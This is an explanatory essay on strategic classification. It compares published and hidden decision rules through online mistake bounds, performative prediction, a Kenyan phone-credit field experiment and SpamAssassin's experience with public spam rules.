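Many universities publish their past cut-off scores, so applicants who cannot see this year's admission rule can often look up last year's. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Han Shao, Shuo Xie and Kunhe Yang work out how many extra mistakes a decision-maker can make over time if it hides each new rule and people respond to the old ones.

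### Counting mistakes on a graph

In each round, the university sets a rule, and one applicant arrives with natural features x and submits an application v. The university accepts or refuses v, then learns whether the applicant was qualified. A manipulation graph shows which changes applicants can make. Each node is a possible application, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an applicant with natural features x can submit x′. Applicants can also submit their natural features unchanged. Each change is either possible or impossible, with no degrees of difficulty.

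The out-degree k_out is the largest number of applications open to any one person. The in-degree k_in is the largest number of natural applications that can end up as the same submitted application.

The mistake bound is the most mistakes the university's learning method can make on any sequence of applicants, however long. It also depends on d, the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules under consideration. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best deterministic method makes on its worst sequence when no applicant changes anything.

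### When the university publishes each rule

Suppose only one of eight preparatory courses is useful, and the university doesn't know which. If nobody could change their application, the university could find out by making only one mistake. It would refuse everyone until it turned away somebody qualified, whose application would show which course is useful.

Now suppose that an applicant with no course has time to take any one of them, and an applicant who has taken one can leave it off the form but has no time for another. The right rule accepts only the useful course. Applicants with no course count as qualified, because they would take the useful one to satisfy that rule. With published rules, an unlucky sequence of applicants can defeat every other choice:

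- If the university refuses everyone, it turns away a qualified applicant with no course and learns nothing about the courses.
- If it accepts people with no course, somebody with a useless course leaves it off the form and gets in. The university doesn't find out which course it was.
- If it accepts only people with certain courses, somebody with a useless one gets in, and the university can rule out only that course.

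It can therefore make seven mistakes before it finds the right rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) proves that any deterministic method can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to the graph's largest degree, even if there are only about that many possible rules. Without manipulation, the number of mistakes would grow at most with the logarithm of the number of rules. More generally, the best bound for published rules is proportional to k_out × d.

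### When applicants know only past rules

If the university hides its current rule h_t, Shao and colleagues assume that applicants estimate it by averaging the earlier ones:

estimate = (h_{t−1} + γh_{t−2} + γ²h_{t−3} + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

A rule has the value 1 for an application it accepts and 0 for one it refuses. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight applicants give to older rules. If γ is near 0, they consider only the last rule, and if it is near 1, they weigh all past rules almost equally. Each applicant submits the reachable application with the highest estimate.

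A graph with three nodes shows the effect. An applicant with no preparation can take either algebra or statistics. A department has accepted only algebra for a very long time, then discovers that statistics is the right requirement and switches to it. The table shows what unprepared applicants do when γ = 0.9.

| Rounds since the switch | Estimate for algebra | Estimate for statistics | Applicant takes | Result |
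|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | algebra | wrongly refused |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | algebra | wrongly refused |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | algebra | wrongly refused |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | algebra | wrongly refused |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 | statistics | accepted |

The department wrongly refuses seven applicants in a row, though its rule is already correct. With γ = 0.99, it would wrongly refuse 69. If it published the new rule, it would make no such mistakes. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

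The department could avoid these refusals by accepting both courses from the start, but some people who naturally have the wrong course would then get in. Suppose there are 50 departments, and algebra is right in all but one. With published rules, the university can require algebra everywhere and make only one mistake, which reveals the exception. If the rules are hidden, it can accept every course that might still be right and eliminate possible rules as unqualified people get in. Shao and colleagues show that this method makes at most two mistakes for each possible rule, or 100 here, however long applicants' memories are. It is worth using when memories are very long, because an abrupt switch would cause 693 wrong refusals with γ = 0.999.

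The in-degree matters because applicants who act on a wrong estimate can conceal who they are, and the university learns less from a mistake when more natural applications can lead to the same disguise. Suppose applicants come from three schools, only one of which prepares them well, and any of them can submit a test score in place of a school record. The university refuses everyone while it looks for the good school. If it publishes that rule, applicants have no reason to hide their school records, so the university can identify the good school from the first qualified applicant it refuses. If applicants instead remember an old rule that accepted test scores, the qualified one submits a score, and the university can't tell which school that applicant came from.

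Leaving out constant factors, the two bounds are

- published rules: k_out × d
- hidden rules: the smaller of d × k_in × k_out × ln(k_in k_out) / (1 − γ) and the number of possible rules.

Apart from the logarithm, secrecy therefore multiplies the bound by at most about k_in/(1 − γ). Shao and colleagues prove that the factor 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable on some graphs if there are enough possible rules, and that the factor k_in is unavoidable on others when applicants respond only to the last rule. They leave open whether one graph can force both. The factor k_in appears even when the rules are published, if applicants who are bound to be refused change their applications anyway.

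### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that some candidate rule would correctly judge everyone who responded to it. A university that found and published this rule would make no further mistakes, so the model favours publication from the start. In the algebra example, every extra mistake is the rejection of a qualified applicant who took the wrong course. The example therefore has little bearing on malware scanners, whose honest users rarely adapt.

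The bounds describe the worst sequence of applicants for a deterministic learning method. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies universities that draw their rules at random, but each applicant sees the drawn rule before responding. The comparison between published and hidden rules is still open for such universities.

The university also has to find out whether each applicant was qualified, including those it refused. Real universities and lenders seldom learn this about people they refuse. Zhao, Mao and Liang (2025), in *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback*, drop this requirement. Their decision-maker sees the true labels only of people it accepts, though it still announces its rule to everyone.

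Applicants who experiment can cause more mistakes than those with long memories. Shao and colleagues consider people who usually choose the option with the best record but occasionally try another, as many standard learning algorithms do. Even with only two possible rules and at most three options per applicant, the university's mistakes can grow without limit, because some qualified applicants keep trying the wrong option after the university has found the right rule. But with the usual settings, the guaranteed number of mistakes grows only with the square root of the number of applicants, so it can be a shrinking share of all decisions.

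### Best responses that never settle

The university in these examples is looking for a fixed target. Against an adversary, the target can move each time the defender reaches it. If the mail provider from the opening example and its spammer take turns to make their best fixed response, the game goes round like this:

1. The provider is checking spelling, so the spammer switches to pictures and gains 0.6 a message.
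2. The provider switches to checking pictures, and the spammer gains nothing.
3. The spammer switches to misspelling and gains 1 a message.
4. The provider goes back to checking spelling, the spammer gains nothing, and the cycle starts again.

The same cycling happens in any finite game with no equilibrium in pure strategies. The players would stop switching only at an equilibrium, so they never stop. Because there are only finitely many pairs of choices, they eventually return to one they have already used. If they break ties the same way every time, they repeat the same cycle forever.

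If all the steps last equally long, the provider loses an average of 0.4 per message, slightly more than the 0.375 it would lose with the best lottery.

### Retraining on what the last rule provoked

Most defenders don't calculate a best response to an opponent. They retrain their detector on recent data, which already reflect how people responded to the previous version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of this process. A rule has parameters θ, such as a bar or a set of weights, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the rule is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the rule's loss on a case z, retraining chooses

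θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ_t)

A rule is stable if retraining on the behaviour it provokes leaves it unchanged. In symbols, θ_S is stable if it minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_S), the distribution of cases that arises under θ_S.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if ε < m/β, where

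- ε is the sensitivity of the data: moving the rule by a distance r moves the data by at most εr
- m is the least curvature of the loss as the rule changes, which must be positive
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change.

If two versions of a rule are a distance r apart, the resulting data differ by at most εr, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεr. Because the loss has a curvature of at least m, the rules that minimise these losses are at most βεr/m apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two versions by at most εβ/m. If this factor is below 1, every starting point leads to the same stable rule.

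Suppose a university sets its bar θ at the average score of the latest applicants, who score 1 point plus ε times the bar they faced. The new bar is θ′ = 1 + εθ. With squared loss, β and m are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

| Round | Bar when ε = 0.5 | Bar when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

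When ε = 0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable bar of 2. When ε = 1.2, there is a stable bar at −5, but the distance to it grows by 20% each round. When ε = 1, the bar rises by 1 every round, so there is no stable bar.

The cycle in Brückner and Scheffer's one-word spam game is also a borderline case, because each new weight equals 1 − w, the amount of the word that the sender left in. If the manipulation cost doubled, the sender would reduce the word only to 1 − w/2. The sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0.5, and retraining would settle at w = 2/3. A higher manipulation cost can therefore make retraining converge instead of cycle.

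Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on credit records of 18,357 people. Simulated borrowers could change three of ten features, including how many credit lines they had open. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these changes were small but did not settle when they were large. Of the sensitivities tested, only 0.01 met the theory's condition for guaranteeing that retraining settles, so the guarantee covers only very mild responses.

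### When no stable rule exists

Sensitivity has no finite limit when a tiny change in the rule can make behaviour jump. In another example from the same paper, the rule is a forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining changes the forecast to 0, which produces an outcome of 1. The forecast alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable forecast exists.

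Economists studied this problem in the 1950s, asking whether a published forecast could still come true after people reacted to it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the answer from Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. If the outcome jumps, the curve can miss the diagonal, and there may be no correct forecast.

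Such jumps are common when an organisation acts on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students could get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off. Students' actual chance of graduating jumped at the cut-off.

Farina and Perdomo show that a defender can always get as close to stability as it likes by choosing among several rules at random. The defender needs a no-regret learning method, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. If the method's total regret after T rounds is R, a random draw from its T rules is within R/T of being stable, however people respond.

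In the forecasting example, a coin toss between 0 and 1 isn't close to stable, because its average squared error is 1, while a fixed forecast of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. A coin toss between 0.49 and 0.51 is close to stable, because its average error is 0.2601, only about 0.01 more than that of the fixed forecast. A method that adjusts its forecast in small, shrinking steps can produce such a mixture, whereas full retraining jumps between 0 and 1.

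By contrast, finding one stable rule can be intractable when people respond strongly. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that the problem is PPAD-complete, which means no efficient general method for solving it is known. Their result for mixtures also covers cases where several organisations' rules affect the same people, and cases where people respond to the whole history of rules, as Shao and colleagues' applicants do.

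Other recent work gives conditions under which ordinary retraining still settles. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can settle despite strong responses if the data contain even a small signal that the rule doesn't affect and the defender suitably normalises or regularises its training. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that using data from the last two rounds extends the guarantee to sensitivities a third higher, by the paper's own measure. In the one-word game, training on the average of the last two rounds ends the cycle. The filter's weight starts at 1 and then 0, moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.44, and gradually settles at 0.5.

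### A stable rule can be a bad one

The credit example shows how retraining can stop too soon. Only people with natural scores above 0 will repay, but anyone will raise their score by up to 2 to get a loan. Suppose the lender publishes a cutoff of 1.5. Everyone with a natural score between −0.5 and 1.5 raises it to 1.5. Of all applicants, 43.3% are in this group and will repay, and 19.1% are in it and won't.

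When the lender retrains, these people all have the same score. Raising the bar would appear to exclude more good borrowers than bad ones. Lowering it wouldn't appear to help either, since nobody now scores between −0.5 and 1.5 and everyone below −0.5 is unqualified. The bar of 1.5 is therefore stable, with an error rate of 19.1%. A bar of 2 would produce no errors, but the lender can't tell this from its data, which don't show who would move up to the new bar.

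Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. The best rule minimises the loss on the data that results from using it, so it is the rule a Stackelberg leader would choose. To find it, the defender has to either predict how people would respond to rules it hasn't used or try those rules out.

If people respond only weakly, a stable rule may be close to a best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are at most 2Lε/m apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable rule is the worst possible one, and its loss can exceed the best rule's by any amount. A defender therefore can't conclude that its detector is good because it has stopped changing.

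### How secrecy changes the pace

When rules are hidden, applicants adapt to a new one slowly, so the university may have to revise its rules more slowly too. To prove their main bound for hidden rules, Shao and colleagues use a method that keeps each rule until it has made 12 mistakes if γ = 0.9, or 111 if γ = 0.99. By then, older rules make up at most a third of applicants' estimate, so anyone who can satisfy the current rule does so. The university waits until that point before using a mistake to choose its next rule. When rules are published, it can learn from every mistake.

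Slower responses can also make retraining steadier. Suppose people respond to a weighted average of past rules, with γ = 0.9, instead of the current rule. In the example with θ′ = 1 + εθ and ε = 0.5, the gap to the stable bar eventually closes by about 5% a round instead of 50%. When ε = 1.2, the bar still grows without limit, but by about 2% a round instead of 20%. In the one-word game, the cycle dies out because the sender no longer overreacts to each new filter. Secrecy can remove a cycle caused by overreaction, but it only delays the outcome when people's responses keep pushing the rule in the same direction.

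Against a spammer, the defender benefits directly from delay. Suppose the mail provider takes a days to respond to a new trick, and the spammer takes b days to respond to a new check. Over a full cycle, the provider loses 0.6 a message for a days, 1 a message for another a days, and nothing for 2b days, so its average loss is

0.8 × a/(a + b)

The average loss is 0.2 if the spammer takes three times as long to respond as the provider, and 0.8 if the spammer responds at once. The lottery's average loss is 0.375, so revising the rules in response to the spammer beats the lottery only if the spammer takes at least 13% longer to respond than the provider does.

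When a provider adds a check, spammers need time to discover it and time to rewrite their messages. Publishing the check removes only the discovery time, so a provider with public rules can still stay ahead if it updates them faster than spammers can rewrite their messages.

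## A field experiment in Kenya with hidden and revealed rules

How much a defender loses by publishing a rule depends on how much people change their behavior in response. Most of the work described so far had to assume or simulate that response, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured it in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They paid people in Nairobi according to how an algorithm classified their phone use, and showed some of them the algorithm's formula.

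The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides whether to lend to someone based on how they use their phone. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Keeping the rules secret does not always protect these lenders. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revision of the earlier paper, cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

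### The app and its weekly challenges

The researchers worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, which recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls, but not what anybody said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people according to the app's prediction of their income, their score on an intelligence test or their overall phone activity. They took the true incomes and test scores from a survey at enrolment, and the true activity from each person's calls and texts in the first week.

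Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which participants had to accept before seeing it. In some weeks the challenge paid a flat sum, so the researchers could observe people's natural behaviour. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent.

In the last eight weeks, the challenge was to be classified favourably. One challenge offered people up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, for using their phones so that the app took them for high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the characteristic being classified, the type of rule and whether the participant saw the rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features, while the strategy-robust rule took gaming into account. Both used three features. People always learned the characteristic and the maximum payment, and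 if the rule was revealed rather than hidden, they also got the formula in plain words and a screen with sliders that calculated what they would earn. Nobody got a hidden-rule challenge after seeing a formula for the same characteristic.

### Measuring manipulation costs

Suppose the app pays β cents for each text, and changing the weekly number of texts by Δ takes effort and money worth ½cΔ² to a person. The person gains most by choosing Δ = β/c, so the researchers could work out c from how much people changed their behavior for a given payment. One extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while one extra cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

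The table uses the final estimates of c from Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

| Behaviour | c, in cents per action squared | Cost of ten more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| texts sent | 0.035 | 1.8¢ |
| texts received | 0.037 | 1.9¢ |
| calls made | 0.48 | 24¢ |
| calls received | 1.11 | 56¢ |

People also differed in how easily they could game the app. It was about 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile than for someone at the 10th, and about 10% easier for people who rated their technical skills highly than for the rest.

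### How the robust rule uses the costs

Let x be a person's natural behaviour, y the payment that person ought to get, and C the table of that person's manipulation costs. The robust rule has a constant α and weights β that minimise the average of

[y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β)]²

Ordinary regression leaves out C⁻¹β, the change in behaviour that the weights cause. A defender who includes it acts as a Stackelberg leader, working out the response to the weights before committing to them.

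In a simple example, payments depend on two uncorrelated features, texts and calls, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The right payment is 2 × texts + 1 × calls. Changing texts by Δ costs a person ½Δ², and changing calls by Δ costs ten times as much. Only half the people ever respond to the rule. If the defender publishes weights of 2 and 1, the people who respond raise their texts by 2 and their calls by 0.1, which adds 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.1 to their payment.

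| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Squared error if nobody adapts | Squared error if half adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Without texts | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Robust | 1.16 | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts by 42% and the weight on calls by only 7%. It also subtracts a constant of 0.72, half of what the people who respond now gain. Dropping texts altogether would be worse, because they still carry a lot of information.

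Gaming causes errors because some people respond more than others. If everybody responded equally, the defender could keep the standard weights, subtract 4.1 from every payment and make no errors, though everybody would have wasted some effort. Gaming can improve predictions if the people who find it easiest are the ones the defender wants to pay.

Retraining can be a poor substitute for a robust rule. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found that a standard rule had a squared error of 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the latest behaviour made the rule alternate between high and low weights on the feature easiest to manipulate. After 1,000 rounds, its error was still above 1,000, compared with 6.9 for the robust rule.

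The standard income rule paid 0.625¢ for each call made and 0.065¢ for each text received, and deducted 0.395¢ for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls, at 0.542¢, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107¢. It also replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.121¢ for each evening text.

### What people did when they saw the formula

The measured costs predict how the average person should respond to the standard income rule. The next table compares that prediction, calculated here as β/c from the 2020 estimates, with the changes in weekly behaviour that Björkegren and colleagues observed during the income challenge. Standard errors are in brackets.

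| | Predicted change if revealed | Measured, rule hidden | Measured, rule revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +1 | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Texts sent | −11 | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Texts received | +2 | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

People who had to guess the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, although it rewarded the opposite. People who saw the formula made more calls and sent fewer texts, as the rule rewarded, but the number of texts they received did not change in the rewarded direction. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the results are compatible with both the predicted best response and no response at all.

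The small stakes may explain much of this. Ten extra calls earned about 6 cents, while the average weekly payment was about $3.30, most of it from the rule's constant, which people received whatever they did. Participants responded much more clearly when the app paid several cents for a single behaviour.

### How accurate each rule was

The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap in dollars between the payment it gave and the payment the person's true characteristic called for. (It is the square root of the average squared gap.)

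| Characteristic | Standard, hidden | Standard, revealed | Robust, hidden | Robust, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.24 | 3.87 | 3.23 | 3.66 |
| Intelligence | 5.15 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.14 |
| Phone activity | 3.66 | 5.76 | 2.97 | 4.01 |
| All three | 4.00 | 4.93 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23% overall. When both rules were revealed, the robust rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's, and only 8% higher than the standard rule's error when hidden. Björkegren and colleagues treat this 8% as an upper limit on the increase in error from transparency, since a hidden rule might leak. But the robust rule also did better than the standard one when both were hidden, so a defender who already used the robust rule would see a larger increase from publishing it, 13%, from $3.80 to $4.31.

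These figures are very uncertain. The increase for the standard rule was $0.93 (standard error $0.72), and the increase from the hidden standard rule to the revealed robust one was $0.31 (standard error $0.66). In the 2025 revision, Björkegren and colleagues estimate the cost of transparency more precisely, at 23% for the standard rule (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3% for the robust rule (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule therefore removed 59% of the cost (standard error 18.7 points). Two standard errors either way gives a range from about a fifth of the cost to nearly all of it.

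Most of the increase in the 2020 results came from phone activity. The standard activity rule paid about 2¢ for each call made and 1.2¢ for each text received, so gaming it was more worthwhile. It also had more accuracy to lose, because three features explained 62% of the variation in activity but only 2% in income and less than 1% in intelligence scores. The income rule is a weak test of how much gaming reduces accuracy, since it barely predicts income even when nobody games it.

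For income, revealing the standard rule raised its error by 63 cents, although the average changes in behaviour would have moved a payment by only about 13 cents at that rule's rates. Either a few people changed their behaviour far more than the average, or the groups differed by chance. There were only 85 weekly observations with the rule hidden and 91 with it revealed.

The choice of characteristics probably favoured the robust rule too. Björkegren and colleagues say that they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and that these may be more sensitive to gaming than a random selection. This is a sensible way to test a method, but it makes the average gain a poor guide to what another defender would get.

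### Estimating the cost before publishing

A defender cannot test disclosure on a few people and then take it back, because those people may tell everyone else. But a defender who has measured manipulation costs can predict the damage while the rule is still secret. Measuring these costs involves paying people to change individual behaviours, which reveals which behaviours interest the defender, but not which are in the rule or how much they count. For the three characteristics together, Björkegren and colleagues predicted a cost of transparency of at most 4%, and then measured 8%. The two figures are close given the margins of error, but the margins are so wide that a much worse prediction would also have seemed close.

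Few defenders could run an experiment of this size, so the researchers also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. For income, the predicted error of a revealed rule was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey answers and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. The survey-based rule therefore achieved about four-fifths of the predicted gain. For intelligence it achieved none, but the predicted gain was close to zero.

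### Volunteers and organised adversaries

The participants resembled ordinary borrowers more than fraudsters. They had volunteered for a study, and each challenge lasted less than a week and paid at most about $10. To approximate what people might discover over a longer period, the researchers held focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with participants at enrolment. But a fraudster with 30 SIM cards can make calls between his own phones, so the costs in the table would not apply to him.

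An organised adversary would also share what it learned, whereas the robust rule relies on a cost distribution measured among people acting mostly alone. If someone sold a program that faked phone activity, changing many behaviours at once might cost almost nothing. The defender would have to measure the costs again, and might have to give no weight to a feature that was useful among the volunteers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for lenders and welfare agencies dealing with the general public than for operators of spam filters.

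The rules were also unusually easy to understand. The researchers used three features so that people could follow the formula, and avoided decimals after focus groups struggled with them. A commercial credit model may use hundreds of features, and publishing all its weights might tell most borrowers very little.

### Misreading a published rule

Even a simple formula can mislead people. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on a college application. An algorithm would score the application, and a bar chart showed how much each part counted. Participants divided ten hours among the parts, with diminishing returns on each.

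| Parts of the application | Weights | People who found a best division |
|---|---|---|
| two | similar | 21 of 27 |
| four | similar | 14 of 25 |
| two | unequal | 5 of 24 |
| four | unequal | 1 of 24 |

With unequal weights, people typically spent too little time on the most important part, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important part, when it was best to spend none. The survey was short and the application was imaginary, and people with a real place at stake might have taken more care.

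To see how such mistakes affect a defender, suppose an interview counts for 80% of a score and a résumé for 20%, and the pass mark is 58. An applicant with 40 for the interview and 70 for the résumé has a true score of 46, but if she thinks the weights are 60% and 40%, she believes she has 52. If the effort required rises with the square of each change, she adds about 7 points to the interview and 5 to the résumé and expects to pass, but her true score is only 52.5. An applicant who starts with 60 and 30 and believes the same weights underestimates his score, and raises it to almost 65 when 58 would have been enough.

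Publication therefore does not guarantee that people respond to the true rule, although Ghalme and colleagues assumed it did when they defined the price of opacity. If people misread the published rule, some of the errors attributed to secrecy will remain. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that misreading helps the defender if it mostly stops unqualified people and hurts if it mostly stops qualified ones. Even a defender who knows about the bias and adjusts the rule can end up worse off than if applicants responded perfectly.

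In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) consider a wider range of departures from best response. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. A defender who ignores these tendencies can guard against changes that people don't make (over-defence) or expect smaller changes than they do make (under-defence).

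Both can occur in the earlier credit example, where only applicants above 0 will repay and the lender makes no mistakes with a published bar of 2 because people will spend up to 2 to reach it. If applicants feel every cost twice as strongly as the model assumes, they give up unless they are within 1 of the bar, and the lender wrongly refuses everyone between 0 and 1, who make up 34% of applicants. If a fear of refusal instead makes them willing to spend 3, the lender wrongly accepts everyone between −1 and 0, another 34%. A bar of 1 would fix the first problem and a bar of 3 the second, but the lender has to know how applicants behave to choose between them.

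Lv and colleagues propose training the classifier on a response model that includes all three habits. The Kenyan method handles some of them more simply, by inferring costs from what people did. If people consistently dislike effort more than they should, the estimated costs are higher and the robust rule accounts for this. It does not account for mistakes people make only when weighing several payments at once, because the researchers measured costs one behaviour at a time. Ebrahimi and colleagues' results suggest that these mistakes grow as rules use more features and weight them less equally.

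## SpamAssassin's public rules

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter whose rules have been public for more than twenty years. Spammers make a living by gaming such rules, whereas participants in the Kenyan experiment had little to gain from doing so. The developers' accounts of how publication affected evasion are practitioners' testimony. They ran no controlled comparison and give no figures for most of their claims. But they faced real adversaries, while those in most of the models are hypothetical.

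### How the filter scores a message

Each SpamAssassin rule checks for one feature, such as a phrase or an oddity in how the sending program formatted the message. Every rule that matches adds its weight to the message's score, and by default the filter treats a total of 5 or more as spam. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* explains that the developers set the weights with a perceptron, a simple neural network trained to minimize errors on mail already sorted into spam and non-spam. The weights in SpamAssassin's published score file are meant to produce about one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages.

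SpamAssassin is a linear filter, the kind that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of queries to get past. A real spammer can read SpamAssassin's weights or run the filter locally. For example, a rule called ACT_NOW_CAPS can add as many as 2.4 points. If a draft scores 6.2, including 2.4 from this rule, removing the phrase that triggered it lowers the score to 3.8, and the draft gets through. The main part a spammer can't read is an optional naive Bayes component, which each site trains on its own mail.

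*A SpamAssassin rule-discovery algorithm* (Mason, 2007) reproduces an advertisement for cheap software that had scored 38.2, even though in theory no careful spammer should send anything that the public rules catch. Justin Mason was one of SpamAssassin's main developers.

The rules now reach users through sa-update, which downloads them separately from new versions of the software. Server notes from SpamAssassin (2020), which administrators were still updating in April 2026, describe two daily jobs. The first runs at 02:25 UTC and recalculates the weights, using logs from volunteers who run the current rules over their own sorted mail. It normally needs usable logs from at least ten volunteers. The second runs at 08:30 and decides which new rules to add to the active set. It also issues an update if the first job failed to issue one.

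New rules start in a developer's "sandbox". Under SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend*, most go out to users only if the developer has marked them for publication. Anyone can still read the unpublished rules, because the sandboxes are in the project's public code repository. The public change log also shows what the developers have just learned to catch. For example, an entry from July 2025 adds detection of some recently observed phishing messages.

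### Eighty per cent in sixteen hours

Around 2005, SpamAssassin's developers debated how to get more and better rules. On the secrecy page of the *Rules Project*, contributor Loren Wilton described a pattern he found "moderately strange". When somebody posted the text of a rule to the users' mailing list, the rule lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and was almost useless within a week. Some rules partly recovered a few months later, and a few never lost effectiveness. But discussing on the same list what a rule did and how it worked did no noticeable harm. Rules already in the distribution also stayed effective, though any spammer could download and read them.

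If Wilton was right, attention probably explains the difference. The distribution contains many rules, most of them irrelevant to any one spammer. A post to the list shows every subscriber a single rule, often while the spam it catches is still going out. Both are formally full disclosure, but the post saves the spammer from having to search for the rule.

The posted rules may also have differed from those in the distribution. People tend to write and post a rule when a particular run of spam is bothering them. A rule posted on the last day of a run would stop matching by the next day even if no spammer had read the list, and it would recover if someone reused the old message months later. Rules in the distribution had been tested and had waited months for the next release, so the short-lived ones had already had time to fail. Wilton did not say how many rules he had in mind or give their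 hit rates. To separate the explanations, the developers could have written pairs of similar rules, posted one of each pair at random, and released the other without comment.

### One rule over seventeen months

Mason's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) presents data on one rule, MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS. When an email has several parts, the sending program makes up a string of characters, called a boundary, to separate them. The rule recognised a boundary format that some spam programs used. It matched 17.5% of the spam in the project's collection and no legitimate mail.

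Bob Menschel contributed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it was in the public repository a day later. It was released to users in mid-September with version 3.0.0. Mason plotted its hits in two-hour windows from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about as effective during the four months when it was public but unreleased. Its effectiveness declined a little more after the release, but slowly, and it was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005.

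Mason suspected that most spammers were slow or unable to change the structure of their messages in response to SpamAssassin. He thought many used pirated copies of spam-sending programs and couldn't get updates. Others probably didn't care, because AOL's customers were a much bigger target.

The graph is better evidence than Wilton's recollection, but Mason picked this rule to show that certain very successful rules can last, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical rule lasts. It also doesn't contradict Wilton, because Menschel submitted the rule through the bug tracker, not the users' list, and the rule concerned formatting that the spam program controlled.

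Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, ran SpamAssassin's tests on 169,274 spam messages collected over five years. They classified the trends as extinction, in which spammers give up a technique; co-existence, in which spammers keep using it despite the filters; or something more complex. This approach covers many rules at once, but spammers can drop a technique for reasons unrelated to a published rule.

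### The secret filter that spammers got past

SpamAssassin's standard answer to calls for secrecy, *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, concedes that publishing the rules alerts spammers "but only to a degree". Some rules keep working because nobody bothers to evade them. One matched the words "My Wife, Jody", from a chain letter that circulated in the 1990s, and it still matched new spam after many years in the filter. Others keep working because they are hard to evade. For instance, spammers who send mail through hijacked computers always risk having those computers listed on a public blocklist.

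The main example against secrecy is a secret spam filter at AOL that spammers tried to evade anyway. A public system called Vipul's Razor let users share fingerprints of the spam they received, so that other people's filters could block identical copies. Spammers then began adding random text to each copy to change its fingerprint. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that the target was Razor and similar open systems, but they later learned from the documentation for a spam-sending program that the random text was meant to get past AOL's filter, which was the same kind of system.

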